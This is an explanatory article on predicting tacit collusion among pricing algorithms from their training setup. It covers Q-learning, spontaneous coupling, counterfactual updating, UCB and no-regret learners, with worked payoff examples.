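# Predicting tacit coordination among learning agents from their training setup

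## Learning agents, tacit coordination and the training setup

Learning agents are programs that revise how they act based on the results they get. Several of them can fall into a joint pattern, in which each agent's actions come to depend on the others' or to fit them, without exchanging messages or making an agreement. Researchers call this tacit coordination. Pricing is the most studied case. Suppose two shops sell rival brands of coffee machine online, and each uses a program that sets a price every hour, records the profit and adjusts. Neither program contains an instruction to cooperate, and neither can contact the other. Some months later, both prices may be close to the competitive level or well above it. The question is how much of that outcome someone could have predicted by reading the two programs and their settings before either one ran.

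Software of this kind is common. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. A reader of the code has to work from the training setup, meaning everything fixed before the agents interact: the algorithm, its inputs, any components it shares with other agents, the learning and exploration settings, the starting values and, for a language model, the prompt and interface. The choice of algorithm can clearly affect prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that Q-learning typically captures about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit in a standard pricing game, while two algorithms of another family settle at competitive prices in the same game. But as Bichler,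 Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, there is no general theory for predicting which algorithms will price competitively and which will not.

### Two example games

The prisoner's dilemma reduces each seller's problem to a choice between cooperating by setting a high price and defecting by setting a low one. Both sellers choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is seller A's profit.

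| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A prices low | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, A earns more by pricing low, whatever B does. A earns 4 instead of 3 if B prices high, and 1 instead of 0 if B prices low. The same holds for B, so both pricing low is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, meaning the only outcome where neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. This equilibrium is the competitive benchmark. The sellers' joint profit is highest when both price high, so that outcome corresponds to monopoly.

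In the repeated pricing game, also called repeated Bertrand competition, sellers can choose among more than two prices. In each period all sellers set prices at the same time, buyers choose, and the sellers collect their profits. If the goods are identical, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and competition pushes the equilibrium price down to the cost of making one more unit. If the goods are differentiated, some buyers stay with the more expensive brand, so the equilibrium price is above cost but below the price a monopolist owning both brands would choose. In the version that Calvano and his co-authors made standard, each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Under their demand formula, each seller earns about 0.34 per period if both charge the monopoly price and about 0.22 if both charge the competitive price. If one charges 1.47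 while the other stays at 1.92, the cheaper seller earns about 0.37 and the more expensive one about 0.12. These four profits rank in the same order as the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

Sellers can sustain high prices when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. Suppose each seller prices high until the other prices low, then prices low forever. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit next round. Pricing high throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Pricing high is worth more whenever δ is above one third. But always pricing low is also an equilibrium, at any δ. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that repeated-game theory establishes which outcomes agents can sustain, but not which one a particular learning process will reach. A forecast therefore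 needs more information, and the training setup is the obvious place to look for it.

### How a Q-learner revises its estimates

Q-learning, the method in most pricing simulations, keeps a table. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the long-run value of taking action a in state s, where the state is whatever the agent can condition on, for instance last round's two prices. After acting, the agent collects a profit π, arrives in a new state s′ and revises the one entry it has just used:

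new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of new evidence. The discount factor δ sets how much the future counts. The last term is the agent's highest estimate for any action a′ available in the new state.

Suppose two sellers play the prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Both priced high last round, and A's estimate for pricing low in that state is 20. A now prices low while B prices high, so A earns 4. In the new state ("A low, B high"), A's best estimate is only 12, because B has tended to price low after such rounds. The revised entry is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 12) = 18 + 1.48 = 19.48. A's estimate for undercutting has fallen even though A just earned the highest payoff in the game. Enough such updates can steer an agent away from undercutting, although nobody programmed the agents to retaliate.

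An agent that always took its top-rated action might never find a better one. Most simulations therefore use ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Calvano and his co-authors let ε fall over time as e^(−βt), where t counts periods. At their main setting of β = 0.000004, an agent still acts at random about 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

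Q-learning is guaranteed, under known conditions, to reach the best policy for a single agent in a stable environment. This guarantee no longer holds in a game, because each agent's environment includes another agent that is also changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to finish their runs before they could establish that nearly all of them had settled.

### Measuring the outcome

Profit gain expresses the result on a scale that allows comparison between markets:

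profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profit gain measures where the observed profit falls on a scale from 0 (the competitive profit) to 1 (the monopoly profit). If the competitive profit is 10, the monopoly profit is 16 and the observed profit is 15, the profit gain is (15 − 10)/(16 − 10) = 0.83.

The measure averages over the agents, so in the prisoner's dilemma two sellers who take turns exploiting each other score 0.5, the same as two who spend half their rounds pricing high together and half pricing low together. It also differs from an index built on prices, which some studies use under the similar name "collusion index". *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) shows that a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels yields a profit gain of 0.70 in the standard game. Since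 simulated agents choose from a short list of prices, a small positive value can also result from rounding. In the 2020 simulations, rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list gave a profit gain of about 0.12.

### Candidate predictors

Observing a rival can help learning agents sustain high prices, but they can also reach high prices without it. An agent can respond to a rival's price cut only if the cut affects something the agent observes. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) compared Q-learners that saw nothing of the rival, its average price since their own last update, or its current price. When the agents updated their prices at different times, high prices held up best among those that saw the current price. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) studied agents that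 received only their own actions and payoffs and had no information that a rival existed. These agents also frequently settled on high prices together. An agent's memory, meaning the past actions on which it can condition its next one, limits how it can use what it observes.

Shared data or models are a second candidate. Two landlords who use the same vendor's pricing software may also share the data it learned from. Agents can share code, learned values or data, and these may have different effects. Douglas and colleagues note that firms using the same vendor's algorithm may arrive at high prices simply because it responds similarly in similar situations, even if the vendor gave it no tendency to overprice.

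Adaptivity covers how fast an agent revises its behaviour, on what evidence and for how long. One shop's program may relearn every night, while another's stays frozen after a month of training. The Q-learner above revises only its estimate for the action it took. An agent with counterfactual updating also revises its estimates for the prices it did not charge, using the profit each would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found in *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing* that the two protocols lead to markedly different market prices. Adaptivity overlaps here with observation, since a seller that sees its rival's price and knows the demand formula can work out what every price on its list would have earned.

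The exploration schedule sets how often an agent tries actions it does not currently rate best, and how that frequency changes over time. A program might test a random price in 1% of periods for as long as it runs, or test heavily in its first weeks and then stop. In the prisoner's dilemma studied by Douglas and his co-authors, agents that keep exploring at a constant rate never learn to price high together in the long run, agents that explore early and then stop sometimes do, and identical agents with no randomness always do.

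Besides those four features, the evidence shows that two others, probably less obvious to a reader of the code, also matter. One is the starting values. Some designers set every initial estimate far too high, so that each action earns less than the agent estimated and the agent tries another. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, gave these starting values to Q-learners without memory in a market where pricing barely above cost is the only equilibrium, and prices stayed well above cost. With neutral starting values and random exploration, the agents almost always reached the lowest price above cost. That comparison changes both the starting values and the method of exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, isolate the effect of the starting values. In their pricing game with a high and a low price, two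 identical learners end at the competitive price from one region of initial estimates and at the high price from another. The influence of a starting value fades more slowly when the learning rate α is lower. After four updates, the starting value still carries 32% of the weight in the estimate when α is 0.25, and 90% when α is 0.025.

The other addition is the design of the rival agents. In the 2026 experiments of Bichler and colleagues, a learning rule called UCB, which favours actions it has tried less often, kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling when it competed against a copy of itself. Against PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, it kept them only 25% of the way. Someone who had read only the UCB seller's code could not have told these cases apart.

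### Genuine and spurious collusion

Tacit collusion is tacit coordination that keeps competitors' payoffs above the competitive level at others' expense. A high price alone does not show what sustains it. In genuine collusion, each agent keeps its price high because the other's learned behaviour would make an undercut unprofitable. In spurious collusion, an undercut would be profitable, but the agents have failed to learn this. The memoryless Q-learners with inflated starting values are an example of spurious collusion, since an agent that cannot condition on past prices cannot punish a past undercut. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats collusion as a special case of supracompetitive pricing, which is any pricing above the benchmark. A feature that predicts high prices may therefore be a poor predictor of retaliation.

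To tell the two apart, researchers usually wait until training has ended, force one agent to cut its price for a single period, and track the prices that follow. In the 2020 pricing simulations, the rival also cut its price, and then both prices climbed back. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. The researchers took these results as proof of genuine collusion.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs and got nearly the same result: the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. They then computed the best possible plan for each agent against its partner's frozen policy. That plan earned 17.5% more, on average, than the behaviour the agent had learned. Rivals also lowered their prices by much the same amount after a forced price rise as after a forced cut, which is odd if the response serves to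 deter undercutting. Their training procedure differed somewhat from the original, and in a rerun closer to it the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, though with only five pairs. The earlier study also has evidence in its favour. After a small forced cut, both of its agents went on to cut further than the original reduction, which a system merely drifting back to its resting point would hardly do. The two findings are compatible, because agents can respond to an undercut in a way that makes the simplest deviation unprofitable but leaves a more sophisticated one profitable. It is therefore safe to call the response "genuine" only when also stating which deviations were tested.

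### Inspection, testing and the standard for a predictor

Design-time inspection means assessing a system from its code, settings, data and prompts without running it. Behavioural testing means running the system, alone or with others, and assessing what it does. The economist Joseph Harrington has recommended both for pricing algorithms. Inspection works best for ruling out behaviour. For example, code that stores no past prices cannot punish an undercut. Inspection is weaker when the result depends on what happens during the run. Douglas and his co-authors show that the same pair of algorithms can end at high prices in one run and low prices in another.

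Prediction also depends on what an outsider may examine. Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe a range of access, from only part of a price history to all the code and training data. An authority between these extremes may query frozen policies, asking what each program would charge after any given set of prices. A price history shows only what the agents did, while queries also show how they would respond to events that never occurred, such as a sudden undercut.

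A feature of the training setup counts as a reliable predictor of coordination if the link between them holds across random seeds (the numbers that start a program's sequence of random draws), opponents and environments, and has been tested on cases that weren't used to find it. When the outcome varies from seed to seed, someone reading the code can at most estimate the probability of coordination, and a single striking run is weak evidence.

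The choice of opponent can affect prices even when all the agents run the same code. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took trained Q-learners from separate runs that differed only in their seeds, froze them and paired them with agents from other runs. On a price index where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly, the average fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The environment also had a large effect. When they divided the same price range into 200 steps instead of 15 and kept the length of training constant, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. An experiment in which Q-learners keep prices high is therefore a poor basis for predicting what they will do in general.

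Testing a pattern on new cases guards against the risk that it fits only the data in which it was found. Eschenbaum and Meylahn examined all 101 equilibria of a game with three prices, picked out five structural measures associated with higher profit gain, and fixed the expected direction of each association before testing them on 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learners in a game with fifteen prices. Three of the measures correlated with profit gain in the expected direction, at strengths between 0.57 and 0.67. Two of those three held up in both further tests, one with a different learning algorithm and one with pairs of agents that had not trained together. The measures describe policies that agents have already learned, so they can't be used to forecast coordination from the training setup, but such a forecast would have to pass the same sequence of tests.

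## Proofs about agents that ignore what others did

Agents that keep no record of their rivals' prices can collude only spuriously, because they cannot punish a rival for undercutting them. They store very little information, in the simplest case one estimate for pricing high and one for pricing low, so researchers can prove results about them as well as simulate them. The proofs show that agents can coordinate without observing their rivals, but they at first seem to conflict on whether the coordination lasts.

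### Spontaneous coupling

Suppose two Q-learners without memory, A and B, play a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller sets a high or low price. Each earns 3 if both price high and 1 if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0. Both explore only occasionally, with a learning rate of α = 0.1 and, to keep the numbers small, a discount factor of δ = 0. After each round, each seller's estimate for the price it just charged moves a tenth of the way towards the profit it just earned.

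While both sellers price high, each seller's estimate for the high price stays near 3. Its estimate for the low price changes only when it experiments. In nearly all experiments, the rival is pricing high, so the experimenting seller earns 4 and its estimate for the low price rises. Suppose A's estimate for the low price has risen to 2.87 and B's to 2.70, and A experiments again.

| Round | Prices (A, B) | Profits (A, B) | A's estimates: high, low | B's estimates: high, low |
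|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2.90, 2.87 | 2.90, 2.70 |
| 1 | low, high | 4, 0 | 2.90, 2.98 | 2.61, 2.70 |
| 2 | low, low | 1, 1 | 2.90, 2.78 | 2.61, 2.53 |
| 3 | high, high | 3, 3 | 2.91, 2.78 | 2.65, 2.53 |

A's experiment with the low price raises its estimate for low above its estimate for high. B loses its profit in the same round, so its estimate for high falls below its estimate for low, and both sellers switch to the low price. After one round of both pricing low, their estimates for low move towards 1, far enough to fall below their estimates for high, and both return to the high price. A still hasn't learned what pricing high earns against a rival that prices low, because both sellers switched and returned at the same time.

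Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates become linked because each seller's profit depends on both prices. In the paper's simulations, pairs of Q-learners without memory repeatedly went through such cycles and priced high most of the time.

### The continuous-time approximation

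The simulated paths are random and jumpy, which makes them hard to analyse, so Banchio and Mantegazza replace them with a smooth path. They let the agents play n times as often and divide every revision by n. As n grows, the randomness averages out, and over any fixed period the estimates follow a path whose speed is the expected revision.

Suppose both sellers currently favour the high price and explore 10% of the time. Half of those random draws land on the high price anyway, so each seller prices low in 5% of rounds. The smooth path is then

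speed of the high estimate = α × 0.95 × (2.85 − high estimate)

speed of the low estimate = α × 0.05 × (3.85 − low estimate)

The values 2.85 and 3.85 are the average profits of pricing high and low against a rival that prices high 95% of the time. The low estimate moves towards the larger value, but its speed factor is 19 times smaller than the high estimate's. Once it catches up, both sellers favour low and the speed factors swap, so the low estimate falls quickly towards 1.15 and the high estimate falls slowly towards 0.15. The two motions push the path back to the line where the estimates are equal, and the cycles in the table shrink to a single resting point on that line. In the example game, the sellers price high 97% of the time at this point, according to the formula.

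Enough exploration removes the resting point. In the family of games that Banchio and Mantegazza study, a parameter g between 1 and 2 measures how attractive cooperation is, and coupling requires an exploration rate below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). The example game matches g = 1.5 after rescaling, so its limit is about 42%. Most Q-learning studies use exploration rates of 10% or less. Above the limit, all starting estimates lead to low prices, while below it some lead to coupling instead. The proof covers sellers that start with identical estimates. When the estimates start out unequal, the smoothed system is chaotic, although its long-run averages look similar.

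### Why counterfactual updating removes the effect

Coupling depends on the agent learning faster about the price it favours than about the other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* proves that an agent whose estimates all move at the same average speed learns the dominant action, the one with the highest payoff whatever the rivals do. This holds for any algorithms the rivals use.

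Counterfactual updating equalises the speeds, because the agent revises every estimate in every round. Suppose both sellers start again from the first row of the table, this time without any experiment, and price high. A raises its high estimate to 2.91. Pricing low would have earned 4, so A also raises its low estimate, to 2.98, and switches to low. B's estimates are now 2.91 for high and 2.83 for low, so it prices high for one more round and earns nothing. Its estimates fall to 2.62 for high and 2.65 for low, so it switches to low too.

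Neither seller ever goes back. In this game a low price earns exactly 1 more than a high price, whether the rival prices high (4 against 3) or low (1 against 0). The gap between the two estimates therefore follows a rule in which the rival's behaviour cancels out:

new gap = 0.9 × old gap + 0.1 × 1

From any starting value, the gap tends to 1 in favour of the low price. When the agents price low together, the estimate for the low price still falls, but so does the estimate for the high price, so the high price never regains the lead.

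An agent usually needs to see the rival's price to update in this way, so more information about the rival can make coordination less likely, provided the agent uses it only to correct its estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza extend the result to pricing games without a dominant price, as long as all sellers learn at the same speed and explore only a little. In the market that Asker and her co-authors simulated, with 100 possible prices and a unit cost of 2, such sellers can end only at one of the two equilibrium prices, about 2.03 or 2.13.

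### What survives rare experiments

The smooth approximation is exact only as the learning rate shrinks to zero. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024, revised August 2026), Xu and Zhao instead keep the learning rate fixed and make exploration rare. They study symmetric two-player games in which the player with the higher price always gets the same losing payoff and some undercut is always profitable. These games include the prisoner's dilemma, price competition between identical goods and several auction formats, but not the differentiated market that Calvano and his co-authors made standard.

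Xu and Zhao first consider agents that don't explore. They prove that play always ends in an absorbing state, a set of estimates after which the agents' actions never change. For example, if both sellers rate the high price at 3 and the low price at anything less, they will price high forever. In the absorbing state that play reaches, both players choose the same action, and it can be any of the available actions. Agents that have stopped exploring can therefore easily settle on high prices.

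Next they let both agents explore at a small constant rate. No state is now permanent, but some are much harder to leave than others. A state is stochastically stable if, as the exploration rate approaches zero, the share of time the system spends there over an unlimited run does not. In the example's competitive state, each seller estimates that the low price earns 1 and the high price earns 0. A seller that tries the high price alone earns 0, so its estimate stays the same. Only a joint experiment can disturb this state, and a single one raises the estimates for the high price to at most 0.3. If each seller experiments once in a million rounds, both do so together once in a trillion. But a series of lone experiments can move the system from any high-price state to the competitive one. The Nash outcome is therefore the only stochastically stable one.

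The difficult part of the proof is showing that this chain does not cycle. With many prices to choose from, sellers undercut each other for a while, jump back to high prices and start again. They jump back because their estimates for low prices are too high at first. A seller that wins the market at a low price earns less than it estimated and eventually abandons that price. By then its estimate for that price has fallen, so the sellers return to the same prices with different estimates.

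Exploration can also undo this progress. After each move, a Q-learner adjusts its estimate for the action it tried toward the profit it earned plus the discounted value of its best action. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the best estimate is 30, the value of earning 3 per round forever. If the seller tries a price it rates at 20 and earns only 1, its estimate for that price rises to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 30) = 20.8, although charging that price forever would be worth just 10.

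The system thus resembles a random walk that never leaves the competitive state once it gets there. In simulations with 100 prices, Xu and Zhao found that the average time to reach that state grew super-exponentially with the discount factor, which is why studies of patient agents rarely run long enough to see high prices collapse. The time became manageable when they barred at least one of the two sellers from trying unprofitable prices.

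Raising the learning rate can speed up or delay competition. Larger revisions shorten the path to the competitive state, but they also make the setbacks larger. With discount factors of 0.25 and 0.5, a lower learning rate always meant a longer wait for competition. With a discount factor of 0.75, lowering the learning rate first lengthened the wait, then cut it sharply, then lengthened it again. A fitted model of the waiting time reproduces this pattern. Someone who knows only the learning rate in a seller's code therefore cannot tell whether raising it would bring competition sooner.

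The outcome also depends on how agents explore. The theorem covers agents that try all their non-favoured actions at comparable rates. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent tries an action exponentially less often the further its estimated value lies below the best one. Xu and Zhao cite a 2024 proof by Arthur Dolgopolov that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can then be stochastically stable. With counterfactual updating, by contrast, play in games with one equilibrium can settle only at the Nash state, even if the agents never explore. Second-price auctions with three unequal bidders have several equilibria, and another group found in simulations that counterfactual updating made bidding in them less competitive.

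### Learners that average everything they have seen

Bandit algorithms are simple learners for repeated choices with uncertain payoffs. Those that Douglas and colleagues analyse rate each price by the unweighted average of all the profits it has earned. For these agents, the outcome depends on how often the sellers' choices match.

Let h be the share of A's high-price rounds in which B also priced high, and l the share of A's low-price rounds in which B also priced low. In the example game, A's average profit is 3h from pricing high and 4 − 3l from pricing low, so high looks better to A only if h + l is greater than 4/3. If the sellers choose independently, h is B's overall share of high prices and l its share of low ones, so they add up to 1 and A never comes to rate the high price above the low one. The same holds for B. The high price can look better only if the sellers' choices are correlated,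 and the type of algorithm determines whether they are.

Persistently random algorithms include agents that explore at a constant rate forever. Douglas and colleagues prove that two such algorithms never learn to collude in the long run, provided their choice probabilities settle down, as they do under constant ε-greedy exploration. If the probabilities never settle, a designer could build persistently random agents that collude.

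*Algorithms that are random early and deterministic in the limit.* Some of these agents choose at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the price with the better average payoff. After a single round of exploration, two of them collude with probability 25%. The probability falls exponentially as the exploration phase grows, and for the example game the paper's approximation gives about 6% after 50 rounds and 0.4% after 100. Other agents reduce their exploration gradually. If they reduce it slowly, collusion is likely when the profit from joint low pricing is less than a quarter of the profit from joint high pricing, with both measured from the exploited seller's payoff. The ratio in the example game is one third, which suggests the agents will settle on low prices. Early price competition can help produce collusion among these agents, because the low price earns a poor average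 payoff when both sellers choose it.

*Algorithms that are deterministic throughout.* The best-known deterministic algorithms are the upper confidence bound (UCB) family, which add a bonus to each action's average, larger for rarely tried actions, and choose the action with the highest total. Two identical UCB agents with identical histories always make the same choice. Both h and l then equal 1, so each seller in effect compares 3 with 1, and they always learn to price high. Random tie-breaking does not prevent this for UCB agents with a reasonable exploration setting. Other differences between the agents make the result erratic. When Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB agents different exploration settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games ended in collusion. When one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% of 71,000 games did. The settings fully determine the result of each game,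 but small changes in them can flip it.

An outsider can therefore know the outcome in advance for identical deterministic agents, and for agents that stay random but whose choices settle. For agents whose randomness fades, Douglas and colleagues estimate the odds of an outcome but do not predict how a given run will end.

The theorem about deterministic agents generalises a finding by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*. They prove that two UCB sellers with two prices and no random variation in demand charge the same price as each other from the third round on, and that the share of low-price rounds shrinks to zero. Each seller tries each price once in the first two rounds. If they do so in opposite orders, both record 0 for the high price and 4 for the low price. These records favour the low price, but because they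 are identical, the sellers experiment together from then on. The average for the high price is 2 after two joint high rounds, and the average for the low price is 1.75 after three joint low rounds.

A seller underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price when its price experiments are positively correlated with its rival's. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) calculate this error in an online appendix for a simulated market where a seller's demand is 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × the rival's price. If the two prices always move together, the seller sees demand fall by only 0.3 for each unit increase in price, when raising its own price alone would reduce demand by 0.9. The best price for the demand it thinks it faces is 0.80, which is the monopoly price and twice the competitive price of 0.40.

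Random demand breaks the link by putting the sellers' early experiments out of step. In the simulations by Hansen and colleagues, the typical price fell from 0.75 with little noise to 0.47 with a lot. Sellers with constant random exploration charged 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. More recent theory is consistent with these results. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites one proof that sellers who ignore their rivals can reach the Nash equilibrium, and another that correlated experimentation leads them to an equilibrium in which each seller prices as if its rival's price moved with its own. Demand noise is a property of the market, so it cannot be determined from the sellers' code alone.

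### What a regret guarantee rules out

Some forecasts require only a proven limit on an algorithm's regret, not details of how it revises its estimates. External regret compares what a seller earned with what one fixed price would have earned over the whole period. Swap regret allows more specific changes, such as charging 79 cents every time the seller charged 80. An algorithm has no regret of either kind if the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

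*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies both notions to a discrete winner-takes-all game in which sellers who tie at the lowest price split the customers. Suppose prices rise in one-cent steps up to a dollar, production costs nothing, and one customer per round will pay up to a dollar.

Two sellers with no swap regret cannot keep prices high in this game. At the highest price that either still charges regularly, a seller makes a sale only when its rival charges the same price, and then the two split the sale. By charging one cent less, it would get the whole sale and nearly double its profit. If it never makes a sale at the highest price, it would do better to charge one cent, which always earns something. It therefore has swap regret unless the highest price is two cents or less, so in the long run each seller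 earns at most one cent per round.

Sellers with no external regret can reach a very different outcome. Suppose both sellers always charge the same price as each other, and that price varies so that the chance that it is at least p is 0.37/p, for any p from 37 cents to a dollar. The average price is then about 74 cents, and each seller earns 37 cents. A seller that switched to one fixed price p would win only when the common price was higher, so it would earn at most p × 0.37/p, or 37 cents again. The sellers therefore have no external regret. But each has a great deal of swap regret, since undercutting the common price by one cent each time would almost double its profit. Maiti and colleagues prove that some pattern of this kind exists for any demand curve that does not slope upwards. In their calculations, the best such patterns gave each of two sellers about 37% of the monopoly profit.

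Although that pattern is possible, ordinary learners may never find it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* constructs one with arbitrarily high prices in a differentiated market, but in its simulations two standard no-external-regret learners, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, priced competitively. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that mean-based learners, which rarely choose a price if another would have earned clearly more against the rivals' past prices, converge to a Nash equilibrium. Forecasting the prices of a no-external-regret seller therefore requires knowing how it learns as well as its regret guarantee.

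Whether no-swap-regret learning keeps prices down also depends on the other sellers. Maiti and colleagues show that one no-swap-regret seller facing one no-external-regret seller can end up at high prices. With three or more sellers, two with no swap regret are enough to force prices down. When all the sellers have only the weaker no-external-regret guarantee, the highest profit they can sustain falls exponentially with their number, and in the calculations it was negligible beyond five. When two no-swap-regret sellers have unequal costs, the higher-cost seller makes no profit, but the price the other charges can depend on both learning rates, which makes it harder to predict.

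### How the results fit together

The theorems differ in their assumptions about how estimates move, who experiments and how long play lasts.

| Source | Estimates | Experiments | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* | Constant step, in the limit of tiny steps | Constant rate | Mostly high prices from some starting values, if exploration is below a limit |
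| Xu and Zhao | Constant step of fixed size | Constant rate, in the limit of very rare experiments | Competition |
| Douglas and colleagues, ε-greedy agents | Average of all past profits | Constant rate | Competition |
| Hansen and colleagues | Average of all past profits, plus a bonus | No random experiments and no demand noise | High prices |

Banchio and Mantegazza take the learning rate to zero while exploration continues, whereas Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and take exploration to zero. In the smoothed system, two sellers that start out identical stay identical, so they always switch prices together. Actual updates come in jumps, and the sellers drift apart, as A and B already have in the first table. If one of them returns to the high price while the other stays low, it earns 0 in each such round, and its estimate for the high price collapses.

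Xu and Zhao checked how much this matters in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. The smoothed theory implies that rarer experiments make cooperation easier to sustain. With a learning rate of 0.05 and exploration of 0.001%, cooperation appeared only when g was at least 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.005, cooperation required a g of about 1.8. The example game's g of 1.5 is below both thresholds, so the 97% figure is a poor forecast for sellers that rarely experiment, even though the theorem behind it is correct.

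Douglas and his co-authors also study constant exploration, but their agents weigh all past profits equally. After a thousand rounds at a low price, one more profit of 1 barely changes the average, while a constant-step learner with α = 0.1 always moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest profit. The studies also define success differently. Douglas and colleagues say that a pair has learned to collude only if, from some round on, both agents always rate the high price above the low one. Coupled sellers keep changing which price they rate higher, so they would fail this test even while pricing high in 97% of rounds.

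UCB sellers are not drawn towards competition in the long run because they experiment at the same time. A seller can discover that undercutting is profitable only by experimenting while the others keep their prices fixed, and identical deterministic sellers with noise-free demand always experiment together after the second round.

A long-run theorem also doesn't specify how long the predicted outcome takes to emerge. Xu and Zhao's result correctly predicts that two patient Q-learners without memory will eventually compete, but a firm could charge high prices for as long as it uses its software and retire the software long before competition emerges. Giving the agents a memory can change even the eventual outcome. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies firms that repeatedly choose quantities and can condition their choices on a public record of past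 play. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and monitor accurately enough, suitable learning settings make every stochastically stable outcome collusive.

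## Proofs about agents that respond to others' past actions

An agent that sees its rivals' actions from the last round can punish undercutting by pricing low, so it is capable of both genuine and spurious collusion.

### What punishment can sustain

The rule of pricing high until anyone prices low, and low forever after, is called grim trigger. Comparing the value of pricing high forever with that of undercutting gives a threshold for δ in any pricing game. Let C be each seller's profit per round when both price high, N the competitive profit and D the profit from the best undercut. Undercutting doesn't pay if

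δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The numerator is the one-round gain from undercutting. The denominator is that gain plus the profit lost in each later round. In the example prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. In the standard differentiated market, a seller that makes the best undercut against the monopoly price earns about 0.41, which puts the threshold a little under 0.4. The threat is also credible, because once both sellers price low, neither gains by raising its price alone.

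Nearly every firm is patient enough to meet this condition. A firm that discounts profits by 10% a year and sets prices daily has a δ of about 0.9997, for example. So the condition is almost useless for predicting which firms will keep prices high.

Several rules can be equilibria in the same game. A seller that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma has 16 possible rules. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) lists the three that can be equilibria when both sellers use the same rule.

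| Rule | After both priced high | After both priced low | After different prices | δ needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | low | low | low | any |
| Grim trigger | high | low | low | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | high | high | low | 1/2 |

Win-stay, lose-shift requires more patience because its punishment lasts only one round. A seller that undercuts earns 4 and then 1, when pricing high would have earned it 3 in each round, so it gains 1 now and loses 2 a round later. With δ at 0.9, all three rules are equilibria, so a forecast has to come from how the agents learn.

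### What the agents remember

Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studies actor-critic learners. Each one estimates the long-run value of its actions and moves its policy part of the way towards the action it rates highest, with some random noise added. The steps shrink over time. If the value estimates become accurate quickly enough, the policies end up following a differential equation:

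speed of the policy = best reply to the rivals' current policies − current policy

Under the equation, the policies stop changing at an equilibrium, where each is a best reply to the others. An equilibrium is stable if the policies return to it after a small disturbance. Possnig proves that the agents reach a stable equilibrium with positive probability and never settle at an unstable one, because noise pushes them away from it. The agents may also end up in a cycle.

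The application is a market in which two firms choose quantities and see only the resulting price, which is partly random and tends to fall as total output rises. Colluding here means producing less. Suppose each firm's memory has two possible values, green and red. Competition, in which both firms always produce the one-shot equilibrium quantity, is stable if b + m lies between −1 and 1, and unstable if it lies outside that range. The term b is the change in a firm's best one-shot quantity when its rival produces one more unit. The term m comes from the memory:

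m = k × δ × (s₁ + s₂) / [1 − δ + δ × (p₁ + p₂)]

Here p₁ is the chance of switching from green to red, p₂ is the chance of switching from red to green, and s₁ and s₂ are the rates at which p₁ and p₂ rise with output. The factor k is the profit a firm loses when its rival produces one more unit, divided by the curvature of its own profit.

Suppose the expected price is 2 minus total output and each unit costs 1. Then b is −1/2 and k is 1/6. If the memory is green after a high price and red after a low one, extra output makes a switch to red more likely and a switch to green less likely by the same amount. The two rates cancel, so m is zero and competition is stable.

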